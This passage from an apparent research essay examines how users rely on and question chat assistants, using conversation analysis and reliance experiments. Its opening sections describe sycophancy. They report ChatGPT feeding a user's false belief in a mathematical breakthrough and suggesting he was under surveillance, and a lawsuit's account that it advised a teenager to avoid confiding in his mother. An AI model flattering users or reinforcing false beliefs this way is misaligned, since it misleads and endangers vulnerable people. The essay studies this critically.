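In the cases so far, the user has objected, but she has less reason to object when the assistant agrees with her. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a benchmark for *social sycophancy*, protecting a user's self-image at the expense of useful advice. The benchmark scores whether the assistant validates her feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have questioned. For example, if a man asks how to make his sister apologise for missing his party, an assistant that immediately suggests tactics has accepted the premise that she owes him an apology.

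In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) examine how such agreement builds up over long conversations. They apply literary close reading to published chat transcripts and compare chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. But actors also create tension and resistance, while the chatbots in these transcripts kept affirming. Roine and colleagues call this *affirmative narration*.

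A clear case for a study of trust is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He raised doubts several times. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT listed famous thinkers such as Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for practical uses, it ran simulations and told him his ideas could break standard encryption. When the agencies he had warned did not reply, it suggested he was probably under surveillance.

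Brooks kept checking his belief with ChatGPT, and each time it gave him more material that supported the belief. He finally asked Gemini, another assistant, which told him he had seen how convincingly a language model can produce a false story. ChatGPT then agreed that much of what it and Brooks had built was simulated. The useful check came from outside the conversation, as it did for the users who compared an assistant's answer with a web page or a law journal.

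Roine and colleagues also read excerpts from lawsuits against OpenAI over users' suicides. According to one complaint, when 16-year-old Adam Raine wanted to tell his mother how he felt, ChatGPT advised him to avoid it for now. Such a reply is dangerous in itself, and it steers the user away from the people best placed to question what the assistant tells him.

These readings show in detail how a reply can absorb a doubt, but not how often this happens, because all the cases are extreme. Lawyers picked the excerpts in the complaints, and Brooks, who now campaigns on the issue, probably chose which parts of his chats to share, as Roine and colleagues acknowledge. The article also calls keeping the user coming back the "obvious reason" for each new twist. The transcripts don't support that claim about motive, because a model that only continued the story so far could produce the same sequence.

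Close reading also can't separate the effect of praise from that of everything else in three weeks of conversation. An experiment could give people the same wrong answer, with or without a compliment on their question, and compare how many in each group look it up.

### Training models to hold and to yield

Once a model has learned to continue text, companies train it further to be helpful, partly on people's ratings of its replies. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raters, and the models that imitate them, sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within about a week because it flattered users too much, and attributed the flattery partly to training on user feedback.

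*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models from before and after this further training. Before the training, the models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version gave way more often afterwards. The models already deferred to claims inside the question itself, such as "A professor said the answer is B", before the further training. Because the two habits have different origins, a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

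Some methods reduce sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) retrained only the parts of two Gemma 2 models that seemed most closely linked to it, and the models then favoured sycophantic replies less on four sets of test questions. Other methods address conversations that go wrong from the start. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models on their own answers to complete requests, and reports that this largely closed the performance gap between complete requests and those given in pieces.

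Making a model less willing to give way can also make it resist users who are right. When Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it hold its answers, it stopped abandoning right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Its accuracy stayed the same. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues more generally that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers.

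Lee tested that alteration on answers given without reasoning. When the models could reason, the signals that predicted giving up a right answer no longer matched those that predicted correcting a wrong one, so it may be possible to train the two behaviours separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour on the number program also suggests this, since it changed wrong answers much more readily than right ones. It did so mostly by working the problem out again, which a user can see and check. For a question like Nadia's, the equivalent would be to look up the current visa rules and show her the page.

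## Where the assumption of mutual orientation fails

Suppose Leila tells a chat assistant that her flight is at six and asks when she should leave home. The assistant advises her to leave at half past three for a 6 p.m. departure. She replies that she meant six in the morning. The assistant apologises and advises her to leave at half past three in the morning, and she asks which taxi firms run at that hour.

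If a friend had sent those replies, a conversation analyst could easily say that the friend took "six" to mean the evening, found out that it didn't, and worked out the time again. With an assistant, the next-turn proof procedure still supports the analyst's claims about Leila. Similar claims about the assistant need a further premise, because the procedure relies on mutual orientation, in which each party attends to the other's understanding.

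### One exchange, turn by turn

Even with a one-word turn, speakers show a good deal about how they understood the previous turn. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, considers someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine". They show that they heard a question, think it is complete, and took it to ask for a description rather than a yes or no. By choosing "Fine" over "Terrible" or a long story, they also show what kind of enquiry they took it to be. If the first speaker then says "That's good", she shows that she heard "Fine" as her answer, took it as good news and isn't waiting for more.

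An analyst can go through Leila's exchange in the same way.

| Turn | What it displays | To whom | What an analyst may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila asks when to leave | She treats "six" as clear enough | The assistant | She saw no need to add "in the morning". Which six she meant is still open. |
| The reply assumes the evening | A reading of "six" as 6 p.m. | Leila | The text fits an evening flight. That the assistant took her to mean the evening needs a further premise. |
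| Leila corrects it | She read the reply as advice about the wrong time | The assistant | She found a misunderstanding, and she claims to have meant the morning. |
| The reply gives a morning time | Advice that fits the correction | Leila | The text fits a morning flight. That the assistant has grasped its mistake needs the same premise. |
| Leila asks about taxis | She goes on from the new time | The assistant | She lets the new reading stand. |

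The inferences about Leila assume only that she has read the replies and is writing in response to them. They would hold even if the replies had come from a table of random numbers, as in Garfinkel's counselling experiment. But they don't extend to her opinion of the assistant. She may think it misunderstood her the way a friend might, or she may be correcting it the way she would fix a typo in a search box.

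When a friend gives a fitting reply, the analyst infers that he understood, without noticing the inference. A friend who writes "6 p.m." thinks Leila is flying in the evening. He would say so if asked, and he might invite her to lunch that day. To infer the same of the assistant, the analyst must assume that it too has settled on one reading of Leila's turn, and that this reading will affect what it does beyond the reply.

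Researchers can look for evidence of this. If Leila later asks what to eat before she goes, and the assistant suggests something light because few people want a meal at three in the morning, the corrected time has affected a matter she didn't mention when she made the correction. If it recommends a café near her house that opens at seven, the correction has changed little beyond one sentence. A single reply would prove little, but a long run of varied questions could support the premise or count against it.

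In a footnote, Pütz and Esposito argue that a chatbot strictly cannot take part in third-position repair, because every turn is a new start for the model. This goes too far, since a person with no lasting memory who reread all their correspondence before each reply could still find and correct their own misunderstanding. It is better to ask whether the new reply goes back to the original request.

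People sometimes give unusually good evidence that they have reconsidered what someone meant. In an exchange Schegloff describes, Annie, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters, asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He began pointing out shelters, and she told him she meant the roads. He said "Oh!", was silent for eight seconds, and checked that she wanted the closed ones before naming Broadway. The silence and the check suggest that he was reconsidering her question. An assistant can also produce an "oh" and a check, but its silences have other causes, and the reply that comes with its "oh" may still be partly based on the old reading.

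### How much a next turn proves between people

The procedure has limits even when both parties are human. A turn has a meaning even if nobody replies to it, and Schegloff warned in 1996 against treating a response as settling what the earlier turn meant. In *Next-turn proof procedure*, van Burgsteden (2023) calls the word "proof" unfortunate because it suggests something definitive.

People can also hide what they have understood, so a next turn displays only the understanding that its speaker is prepared to show. Van Burgsteden discusses the cross-examination of a woman in a rape trial, first analysed by Paul Drew. The defence lawyer put it to her that she had known the defendant was interested in her. After 1.3 seconds she answered that he had asked how she had been, and "just stuff like that". She most likely saw where the lawyer was heading and chose words that neither confirmed his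 claim nor openly denied it. An analyst who took her answer at face value might instead conclude that she had heard a question about what the man said.

Sometimes a response treats the earlier turn as an action its speaker never quite performed. For example, a woman tells her neighbour that she still has all those boxes to bring down, and he offers to help. She hasn't asked him, and could deny that she was going to. *When requests are not articulated* (Rossi, Stivers and Chalfoun, 2026) examines situations like this, in which people respond to a request that the speaker approaches but never makes. *Action Ascription in Interaction* (Deppermann and Haugh) describes responses as a major part of how people understand actions in context. On that view, the neighbour's offer is evidence about her remark and also helps to settle what the remark will count as.

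*On the "next-turn proof procedure" in the analysis of social interaction* (Gubina, Deppermann and colleagues, 2026) examines remarks about practical trouble, which are a particularly hard test for the procedure. Suppose two people are putting up a shelf and one says, "This screw won't go in." If the other hands him a different screwdriver, she has treated the remark as a call for help, though this doesn't prove that he wanted a screwdriver. If she tells him to push harder, she has treated it as a call for advice. But if she just carries on sanding, the analyst can't tell whether she took it as a passing comment, was too busy to respond or thought he should sort it out himself.

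*Coding actions in social interaction* (Deppermann and Gubina, 2025) lists actions that get no response as a recurrent problem in sorting talk into types, and notes that the person who produces an action and its recipient may understand it differently. They may never discover this. The linguist John Gumperz observed that people frequently leave an encounter feeling that it went very well, and later find that they disagree about what was said.

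The procedure needs the premise that the other party is following, whether Leila is talking to her friend or her assistant, so it doesn't give her proof with one and guesswork with the other. Between people, this premise is part of what Garfinkel called the trust conditions, and each can hold the other to it. If the friend turns out not to have been reading her messages, Leila can complain that he wasn't listening. With an assistant, it is disputed whether anyone is following in that sense.

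### Suchman and the photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman met this problem in the early 1980s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where engineers had attached what they called an expert help system to a large and complicated photocopier. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the idea was that designers could make the machine understand its users if users could not understand the machine. The system inferred the user's plan from whatever actions it could detect, then used that plan to interpret what the user did next, according to a summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman's study of the system.

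Suchman videotaped people using the copier for the first time. Duguid reports that things rarely went according to either the human's plan or the machine's. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman explains why a plan is a poor guide to what someone is doing. She compares it to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can look at the landscape as well. The copier had a plan but very little information about the user's situation.

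Suchman took face-to-face conversation as the richest form of communication and asked what other forms lack. A lecturer, for example, sees wrinkled brows and explains a point again, or sees nods and moves on. She called communication between people and machines "an extreme form of resource-limited interaction". To show what was missing, she set out her transcripts in four columns: the user actions the machine could not detect, those it could, what it showed users, and the design rationale behind its responses. The table below turns her columns into rows and adds a present-day assistant.

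| | Suchman's copier | A chat assistant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User's conduct that doesn't reach the machine | Talk with a companion about what an instruction means, puzzled looks, hesitation | Doubts she keeps to herself, a check in another window, talk while the microphone is off |
| User's conduct that reaches the machine | Buttons pressed, doors opened, paper trays filled or emptied | Typed messages and, if she provides them, speech, images, files and linked accounts |
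| What the user sees | Instructions on a display | The reply, and often searches and a summary of reasoning |
| What stays out of the user's sight | The designers' reasons for each response, including the plan it assumed | Hidden instructions, some stored notes, the model's internal processing |

The users and the machine shared only what was in the two middle rows. Nearly everything that made sense of the users' conduct was in the top row, in their discussions of what the machine required and whether they had done it. The machine could not distinguish a hopelessly confused user from one who was proceeding correctly if both pressed the same buttons.

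Suchman described two kinds of breakdown that followed. In a *false alarm*, users conclude that they have made a mistake when they haven't. In a *garden path*, they make a mistake that goes unnoticed, and the machine's next instruction seems to confirm that all is well. Garden paths are more relevant to over-reliance. Suppose the assistant had told Leila only to "leave at half past three". She would have taken this to mean 3:30 a.m., which fitted her question. But the assistant might have based its advice on an evening time, with an allowance for afternoon traffic, and neither party's next turn would have exposed the difference.

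The "6 p.m." in the reply let her see the wrong assumption. In Suchman's account, people often fail to recognise what the other party intends, and mutual intelligibility depends instead on having the means to notice and deal with uncertainty when it arises. By that standard, an assistant that misreads "six" but states its reading serves its user better than one that usually guesses right without stating its guess.

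### What assistants receive now

A present-day assistant can receive far more information than the copier could. Leila can photograph her booking, or connect her calendar so that the model receives the departure time before she asks. Voice models that process speech directly can receive a doubtful tone along with the words, and a camera can show them a frown. This extra information can prevent many misunderstandings of the kind Suchman recorded.

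However, a system can receive something without treating it as relevant. The card players in *Everything Counts* could gesture in view of the phone without setting off a reply, because it responded only to sound. Similarly, a model may receive an image of Leila frowning and produce the same next sentence it would have if she had smiled. An experimenter could test this by keeping her words the same and changing only her expression.

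The new sources of information also create an imbalance that the copier did not have. The assistant may receive a calendar entry that Leila has forgotten, or a stored note from last year about her dislike of early starts. If it then recommends a later flight, she may not know why. Mutual orientation requires each party to have some idea of what information the other is using, and here it may be the user who lacks this.

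Analysts have also lost a way to find out why the machine responded as it did. Xerox's designers had written the copier's rationale, so Suchman could find out why it had displayed a given instruction. A large language model, unlike the copier or ELIZA, has no such written rationale.

### Is it a conversation?

Researchers who accept most of these facts still disagree about whether such exchanges are conversations. In *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995), Graham Button, Jeff Coulter, John Lee and Wes Sharrock argued against the idea that a machine shows thought or understanding by performing as a person would. They held that whether a machine thinks or understands depends on what those words mean, which no test of performance can settle. A recording in the next room that sounds exactly like a pianist may fool us, but we don't credit the equipment with musical skill. Similarly, a pupil who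 reads correct answers off a note has not shown that she understands arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a machine does not converse merely by producing the right turns.

The comparisons with a pupil using a note and with a recording fit current models less well than they fit the machines of 1995. The pupil fails as soon as the teacher sets a new sum, and a recording can't respond to a request for something slower, but current models cope with questions that nobody has asked before. The banknote comparison supports Button and his colleagues better, because a banknote's validity depends on who issued it, however well it is made. The disagreement is over whether someone can demonstrate understanding with new examples, as they can with arithmetic, or whether understanding depends on its origin, as a banknote's validity does.

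Martin Porcheron and colleagues, who studied Amazon's Alexa in people's homes, also argue that people use such a device within their conversations with each other rather than converse with it. Between people, a turn becomes a question partly through the answer it receives, whereas a voice interface classifies the user's words according to a fixed design. When Alexa treated an instruction as a question, its users saw the response as a fault to fix rather than a reason to reinterpret what they had said.

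Korbut, in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, replies that people make the same mistake with each other and correct it in the same way. His evidence is 100 calls to the municipal call centre of a large Russian city, all those that its new chatbot took within a few minutes one day in May 2019. The chatbot picked out keywords and matched them to one of a few dozen topics. It told callers not to be silent if they said nothing for four seconds after its opening question, which happened in 26 per cent of the calls.

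Some callers adapted to the chatbot by reducing their enquiry to a single word, as if using a search engine, and some by changing the speed, volume and intonation of their speech. One woman who wanted a telephone number worded her request three different ways. In Korbut's reading, she took the chatbot's silence to mean that it had trouble with her wording, as she would have with a person, when it may have been waiting for her to finish. After a long silence, another caller murmured something about the machine to someone beside him, apparently wondering whether to talk to it at all.

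From this Korbut concludes that an interaction counts as conversation if at least one party can understand every turn as part of the conversation and the system keeps to the basic procedures of one speaker at a time and a change of speaker. The callers could understand the turns this way, so they were conversing, even if the conversation was difficult. He also rejects the suggestion that the callers were really talking to the programmers. Callers know that somebody programmed the chatbot, but not how, and they fit their words to what it seems able to handle.

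Korbut makes a good case that people bring the methods of conversation to these calls, but his definition of conversation is very broad because only one party has to satisfy it. It also covers Garfinkel's sessions, in which students understood every random "yes" and "no" as advice and the experimenter waited his turn. Korbut could accept this, since he wants to study how people make sense of machines, but his definition doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the other party is following.

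Pütz and Esposito also do without a shared understanding, but for a different reason. They start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that people are closed to one another and never exchange thoughts. Communication happens when a receiver uses a message to form their own thoughts, which always differ from the sender's. If Leila reads "half past three" and thinks about taxis and her alarm clock, that counts as communication on this theory. Whatever produced the message need not have thought anything, as long as its contributions are informative to her and suit the occasion.

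The theory neatly explains how an exchange can be useful without settling what goes on inside the machine. But it fits poorly with their other claim, that understanding is "reserved to human users". If successful communication does not require understanding, then success is evidence neither for nor against the machine's understanding. They have to support the claim with the chatbot's failures, such as its muddled account of the broken violin, and those came from GPT-3.5. Whether the machine understands matters less to their practical conclusion, which is that users should be taught a new way of communicating that suits the machine, with a critical attitude towards its output.

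In the conference abstract *Making Sense through Disagreement*, Pütz draws on a collection of two million chats and suggests that people question faulty output with subtly altered versions of the methods they use on each other. Pütz doesn't specify the alterations in the abstract.

Elizabeth Stokoe and colleagues (2026) want to judge whether something is conversational by the structures of human interaction, including turn-taking, repair, the way sequences unfold and the parties' rights to knowledge. They argue that this standard is descriptive, since conversation analysts describe conversations without calling them good or bad, as geologists describe pebbles on a beach. Critics fault language models for assuming too much too early and talking at too great a length, but the salespeople and customers in Stokoe and colleagues' recordings do both, and their calls, though perhaps tiresome, are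 still conversations.

Stokoe and colleagues' main example is a *pre-sequence*, talk that prepares the way for an action. A woman phoned a holiday company and, before asking for anything, explained why she was phoning instead of using the website, describing herself as a lady of a certain age. The salesperson laughed along and let her continue, and she soon said she wanted to make a booking. Stokoe and colleagues gave two versions of her opening to a bank's chatbot, which failed both times to recognize what she was doing. A large language model did recognize it, but instead of letting her continue, as the salesperson had, it replied with a greeting, several reassurances, an offer to handle everything and two questions about her trip.

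One opening line can't establish how models handle such moments in general, and a bank's chatbot was an odd choice for a call about holidays. Asking conversation analysis for evaluation criteria is also somewhat at odds with its practice of not evaluating. This is less of a problem if the criteria concern which resources a system can use rather than how pleasant it is. An analyst can determine whether an assistant treats the preparation for a request as preparation without judging how good the response is.

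Whether we call these exchanges "conversation" matters little for the study of reliance. Korbut describes what the human does, while Button and his colleagues address what we may say about the machine. Leila can therefore be conversing in Korbut's sense even if the machine is not conversing in the sense Button and his colleagues use.

### Can a model follow its user?

The argument that current models do more than produce fitting words starts from how people judge each other. We decide whether a friend has understood us by whether his conduct keeps fitting what we meant as circumstances change, not by inspecting his brain. If a model's conduct does the same, anyone who denies that it understands needs a reason other than that it is a machine.

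In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of working out what somebody thinks or means. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at spotting social blunders, apparently because it avoided committing to conclusions it was able to reach. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Also in 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues found that they could read a user's apparent age, education and social standing from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. When they altered that activity, the model's answers changed accordingly. So at least one model formed something like a picture of its user and used it in replying, which counts against the view that replies only echo the wording of the last message.

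More recent work shows models reading whole exchanges closely, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it made predictions from transcripts in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. The language model that Stokoe and colleagues tried also recognised that an explanation about age and websites was leading up to a request for help.

This is enough to reject the claim that nothing in a model corresponds to following a partner, but it does not show that a model is following Leila in a given exchange. Tests of reasoning about other minds mostly concern characters in short stories, and representing who the user is differs from keeping track of what she has understood so far. Models also fail to use what they can infer, as when they could recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it without asking what it means.

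Mutual orientation requires more, since each party must also expect the other to be attending. A friend who tells Leila to leave at half past three will notice if her answer makes no sense, and will wonder whether she misread him. An assistant would show something comparable if it noticed that her question about taxis only made sense for the wrong day, and raised this unprompted. Capable models can do this in some cases. Experiments on particular models are needed to establish how regularly they do it without being told to look, and the results would show whether the premise that the proof procedure needs is true.

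### Judging who is speaking

People in a conversation interpret each other's words and also judge who, or what, is producing them, and each judgement affects the other. Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall examine this in their 2023 article *Suspicious Minds*, where they call the two kinds of judgement *sequential* and *categorial* analysis. Garfinkel's students used both when they heard each "yes" as an answer because it followed a question, and as advice because they took the speaker to be a counsellor.

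People use a recorded voice called Lenny to waste the time of telemarketers and fraudsters. The University of Gothenburg's *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction* reports that a would-be scammer who believes he has reached an elderly man may listen patiently to the man's confused and repetitive stories for a long time. The program cannot understand anything the caller says. It plays a greeting, waits for a silence of about a second and a half, plays three fixed phrases in turn, and then loops through twelve more until the caller hangs up.

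Marc Relieu and colleagues transcribed 200 of these calls, which lasted ten minutes on average. Callers said outright that they were talking to a machine in only 5 per cent of them. That figure leaves out callers who realised it and hung up without saying so. The recordings also came from the internet, so long and funny calls may be overrepresented.

Lenny's design exploits repair. Right after the greeting, Lenny apologizes that he can barely hear the caller. Callers sort out the supposed problem with the line, then take him to be an old man who is hard of hearing, which fits everything odd he does afterwards. A recording that is not oriented to anyone can therefore produce a fitting next turn, even one that initiates repair.

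In one call that Ivarsson and Lindwall analyse, a woman trying to book an air-conditioning service was still asking for Lenny's first name after nearly ten minutes, for the eighth time. When she asked whether another member of the family was available, the next phrase happened to be an emphatic "Yes, yes, yes", and she took it as an answer. Lenny then began a 46-second story about his daughter that he had already told, and the woman pointed out several times that he was repeating himself. She eventually decided that he was mentally impaired and gave up, but she had not considered that he might not be a person.

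The few callers who did consider that they might be talking to a machine immediately saw the whole call differently. One man exclaimed that he had been talking to a recording for five minutes, when it had been eighteen. There was nobody to sell to, so his earlier explanations had been pointless. Another caller asked "Are you a robot?" and stayed on for more than twenty minutes. He stopped trying to sell anything and repeated phrases to find out what the system would do.

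Ivarsson and Lindwall use such cases to separate two senses of understanding. In the first, a party shows understanding by producing a relevant turn at the right moment, which every conversation needs in order to proceed. In the second, understanding is a lasting capacity, as when we say that someone understands Swedish even while she is asleep. Lenny's "Yes, yes, yes" looked like the first kind, but the program had none of the second. In Leila's case, the further premise is needed to infer the second kind from the first, although a language model gives far better grounds for that inference than a loop of recordings does.

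### How suspicion disrupts understanding

People can make the opposite mistake too. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In a call to a hair salon it said "mhm" with a rising tone, and the conference audience laughed. Nothing in the recording suggests that the woman at the salon noticed anything unusual, though Google had presumably chosen a call that went well. Once people knew what such a system could do, they began listening to other recordings for signs of a machine.

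One of these was a call to book a table at a restaurant. Online commenters pointed to a 1.5-second pause near the start and to how abruptly the caller came to the point. The caller also began one answer with "it's" and changed it to "Her first name is Anna", which a suspicious listener could hear as a programming error or a clever imitation of human hesitation. The caller later turned out to be a person. Nothing had gone wrong in how the caller spoke, and the booking succeeded.

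Ivarsson and Lindwall compare hearing a voice as human or machine to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who knows about both animals can see either one in the same lines. A listener who suspects a machine hears every pause as evidence, and since all human speech contains pauses, even a human speaker keeps adding to the suspicion. Ordinarily, people take a voice to be a person's without considering the alternative and get on with the call. Garfinkel thought interaction required this sort of background trust.

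In his experiment, when a student lost that trust and remained suspicious, the student heard the counsellor's replies as "mere speech" rather than answers and was unwilling to continue for a time. Someone who suspects a trick has no firm basis for taking a turn as an answer, an excuse or a joke, because each could be part of the trick. Efforts to restore understanding are open to the same doubt. If Leila suspected that her friend was deliberately misleading her about the airport, she would also suspect his apology and the new departure time.

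Ivarsson and Lindwall see no good policy for someone who can't tell people from machines by ear, because some voices will deceive her if she trusts them all, and she will treat some people as machines if she suspects them all. So they want artificial agents to identify themselves, preferably with a voice that is clear but recognisably synthetic. This is sensible, but their evidence is a handful of calls and the comments on them, which shows how suspicion works but not how common it is.

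Leila knows that she is typing to a machine, so she would learn nothing from disclosure. She still has to decide what sort of machine it is, and this affects how she interprets its replies. Suppose it advised her to leave at one in the morning for the six o'clock flight. If she thinks it is well informed, she may suppose that it has found roadworks on the route. If she thinks it makes things up, she will take the advice as a mistake. The advice fits either view, just as Lenny's repetitions fit a forgetful old man.

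She can avoid this problem without distrusting the whole reply. If she checks the airline's bag-drop deadline, she tests one claim and can still take the rest of the reply as an answer to her question. Asking the assistant why it chose one o'clock may also help, if it names roadworks that she can look up. A user who had dismissed the whole reply as mere speech would have no reason to ask.

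## What transcripts can and cannot show about over-reliance

Ingrid is settling her father's estate and asks a chat assistant 100 questions about forms, deadlines and tax. The assistant gets 80 right and 20 wrong. She visibly doubts 29 of the 100 answers, close to the rate that Biswas and Lin found, and goes along with the other 71. Someone reading her chat log can count the doubts, but the count doesn't show how well she catches errors.

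The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong answers that a user acts on, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of right answers that the user rejects. To calculate either rate, an analyst has to know whether each answer was right and what the user did with it.

### Where the doubts fall

If Ingrid rejects every answer she doubts and acts on all the others, the two rates depend on which answers she doubted.

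| Ingrid's 29 doubts | Wrong answers she acts on | Right answers she rejects | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers, 9 right ones | 0 of 20 | 9 of 80 | 0% | 11% |
| 6 wrong answers, 23 right ones | 14 of 20 | 23 of 80 | 70% | 29% |
| 29 right answers | 20 of 20 | 29 of 80 | 100% | 36% |

She acts on 71 answers in every row. All of them are right in the first row, while 20 are wrong in the last, and some of those may lead to a penalty. The middle row shows roughly what would happen if she randomly chose which answers to doubt.

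Neither rate is enough by itself. If Ingrid rejected all 100 answers, her over-reliance rate would be zero, but she would have rejected 80 good ones. The two kinds of mistake also differ in cost, since an unnecessary call to a solicitor usually costs less than a missed tax deadline.

A count of doubts is more informative when doubts are rare. If Ingrid had doubted only 5 answers, she would have acted on at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of at least 75 per cent. In general, if *w* of 100 answers are wrong and she doubts *d*, she acts on at least *w* − *d* wrong answers (or zero if that is negative) and at most *w* or 100 − *d*, whichever is smaller. The analyst still has to get *w* from a source other than the log.

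### What a log leaves out

People act on answers they have doubted and discard answers they seemed to accept. Suppose the assistant gives Ingrid the wrong tax threshold. She opens the tax office's website, finds the right figure, writes it on her form and asks the assistant about the next box. Her log shows a wrong answer followed by a new question, as it would if she had copied the wrong figure.

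Biswas and Lin used records that contain no clicks on sources and no browsing outside the chat. They point out that outside checking can count as either "challenging" or "accepting", depending on what the user types next.

A log of sent messages omits deleted drafts and hesitation, and it usually omits what the user later does with the answer, for example at a bank or a solicitor's office.

Garfinkel noticed a related problem while working with LYRIC, a teaching program he tried to make fail. At the end of a printout from February 1969, he contrasted "docile texts" with texts available as a "first linear time through". According to Eisenmann and colleagues, the docile text is the finished transcript, which no longer changes as someone inspects it. The first time through is the work of having the conversation at a keyboard without knowing what the next line will be. They argue that Weizenbaum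 and others took docile texts as evidence of users' delusion, when those texts no longer showed the work that had made the exchange meaningful.

Much of this is their reconstruction, because Garfinkel left only a sentence or two. It is still a useful warning about hindsight. An analyst who knows that the threshold was wrong may read Ingrid's "Great, thanks" as gullible. But when she typed it, she had a plausible figure in a well-written answer, and the previous 30 answers might all have been right.

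### People around a voice assistant

Other people in the room can also decide what happens to an answer. *Conversational AI* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2022) analyses four short episodes from audio recordings of households that had an Amazon Echo for a month. The Echo is a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, Alexa, which responds when it detects its name.

In one episode, a couple called Joanne and Rob wanted to hear Kate Bush, but Alexa told them it couldn't find any songs by her. Joanne then began to ask it who sang something, drew out the word "sings" and stopped. Rob quietly supplied the title "Wuthering Heights", and Joanne repeated it aloud. Alexa answered that the song was by Kate Bush, and Joanne laughed.

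She laughed at the mismatch between the two replies, and she shared the laugh with Rob rather than the device. A log of commands and replies would probably contain both replies but no sign that anyone had noticed the mismatch. It would also record the question as coming from one user, although Rob had provided half of it.

In another episode, at a party, Nikos and Isabel asked Alexa for New Year's music and got instrumental jazz. Isabel, laughing, told it that this was not what they wanted. Nikos told it to shut up, which is a valid command for stopping it, and Isabel then apologised to Alexa for his rudeness. Reeves and Porcheron hear the apology as Isabel using Alexa to tease Nikos, though on paper it looks like politeness to a machine. They use the episode to argue against the theory that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers.

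In a third episode, a family was having dinner when Susan wondered aloud how to tell Alexa that she had bought the things on her shopping list. Because she had said its name, Alexa read the list out. Her husband Carl waited for a pause and told her what to say, leaving out the name so that he wouldn't set it off again. In the last episode, a daughter got Alexa to resume her music over her mother's objection, so the music starting did not mean that the household had approved of it.

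These episodes show people assessing replies together, but the stakes were low and most of the errors were obvious. Anyone can tell when they hear jazz instead of what they asked for, but a family would not notice a wrong tax threshold unless one of them knew better, as Guillaume did in the card game in *Everything Counts*.

Shared use also makes it harder to say who relied on an answer. In *Distributed agency in smart homecare interactions*, Albert and Hall (2024) studied a care worker and a disabled person who coordinated their routine using a voice assistant. Albert and Hall describe the resulting actions as the work of all the participants, including the device. If the care worker asks about a medicine and the disabled person takes it, a researcher calculating an over-reliance rate could count either of them as the user.

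### Experiments that know which answers were wrong

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by preparing the answers themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult yes/no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. An answer could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

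The table shows the share of participants who agreed with a wrong answer, the share who disagreed with a right one, and the share who wrote a follow-up question after a wrong one. Participants never received replies to their follow-up questions.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Wrote a question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 78.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% |
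| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 47.1% |
| Both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

The last column shows why follow-up questions in logs can mislead analysts about over-reliance. When a wrong answer came with sources, fewer people asked a follow-up question than when it came with nothing, but fewer also agreed with it. An analyst who saw only the questions would have concluded that sources made people less critical. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, questions fell by almost 38 percentage points and agreement rose by less than 5. Visible questioning and over-reliance can therefore change by very different amounts, and sometimes in the same direction.

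But people can agree with Theta without relying on it. Many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's, because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The 78.2 per cent figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The differences between rows are more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned the types of answer to the questions. Asking participants for their own answers first would have shown how many changed them after seeing Theta's.

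Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. But only three explanations were inconsistent, and the questions they accompanied may have been easier.

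### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant expresses doubt. The researchers used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and a model picked one from 24 and placed it on a board. The model chose the wrong piece in nearly two thirds of turns. In an online study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read exchanges from the recordings and indicated what they would do next in the person's position. Each participant saw one of five versions.

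| What participants saw | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted right placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Plus the description, and hedges on about half the wrong placements | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Plus the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

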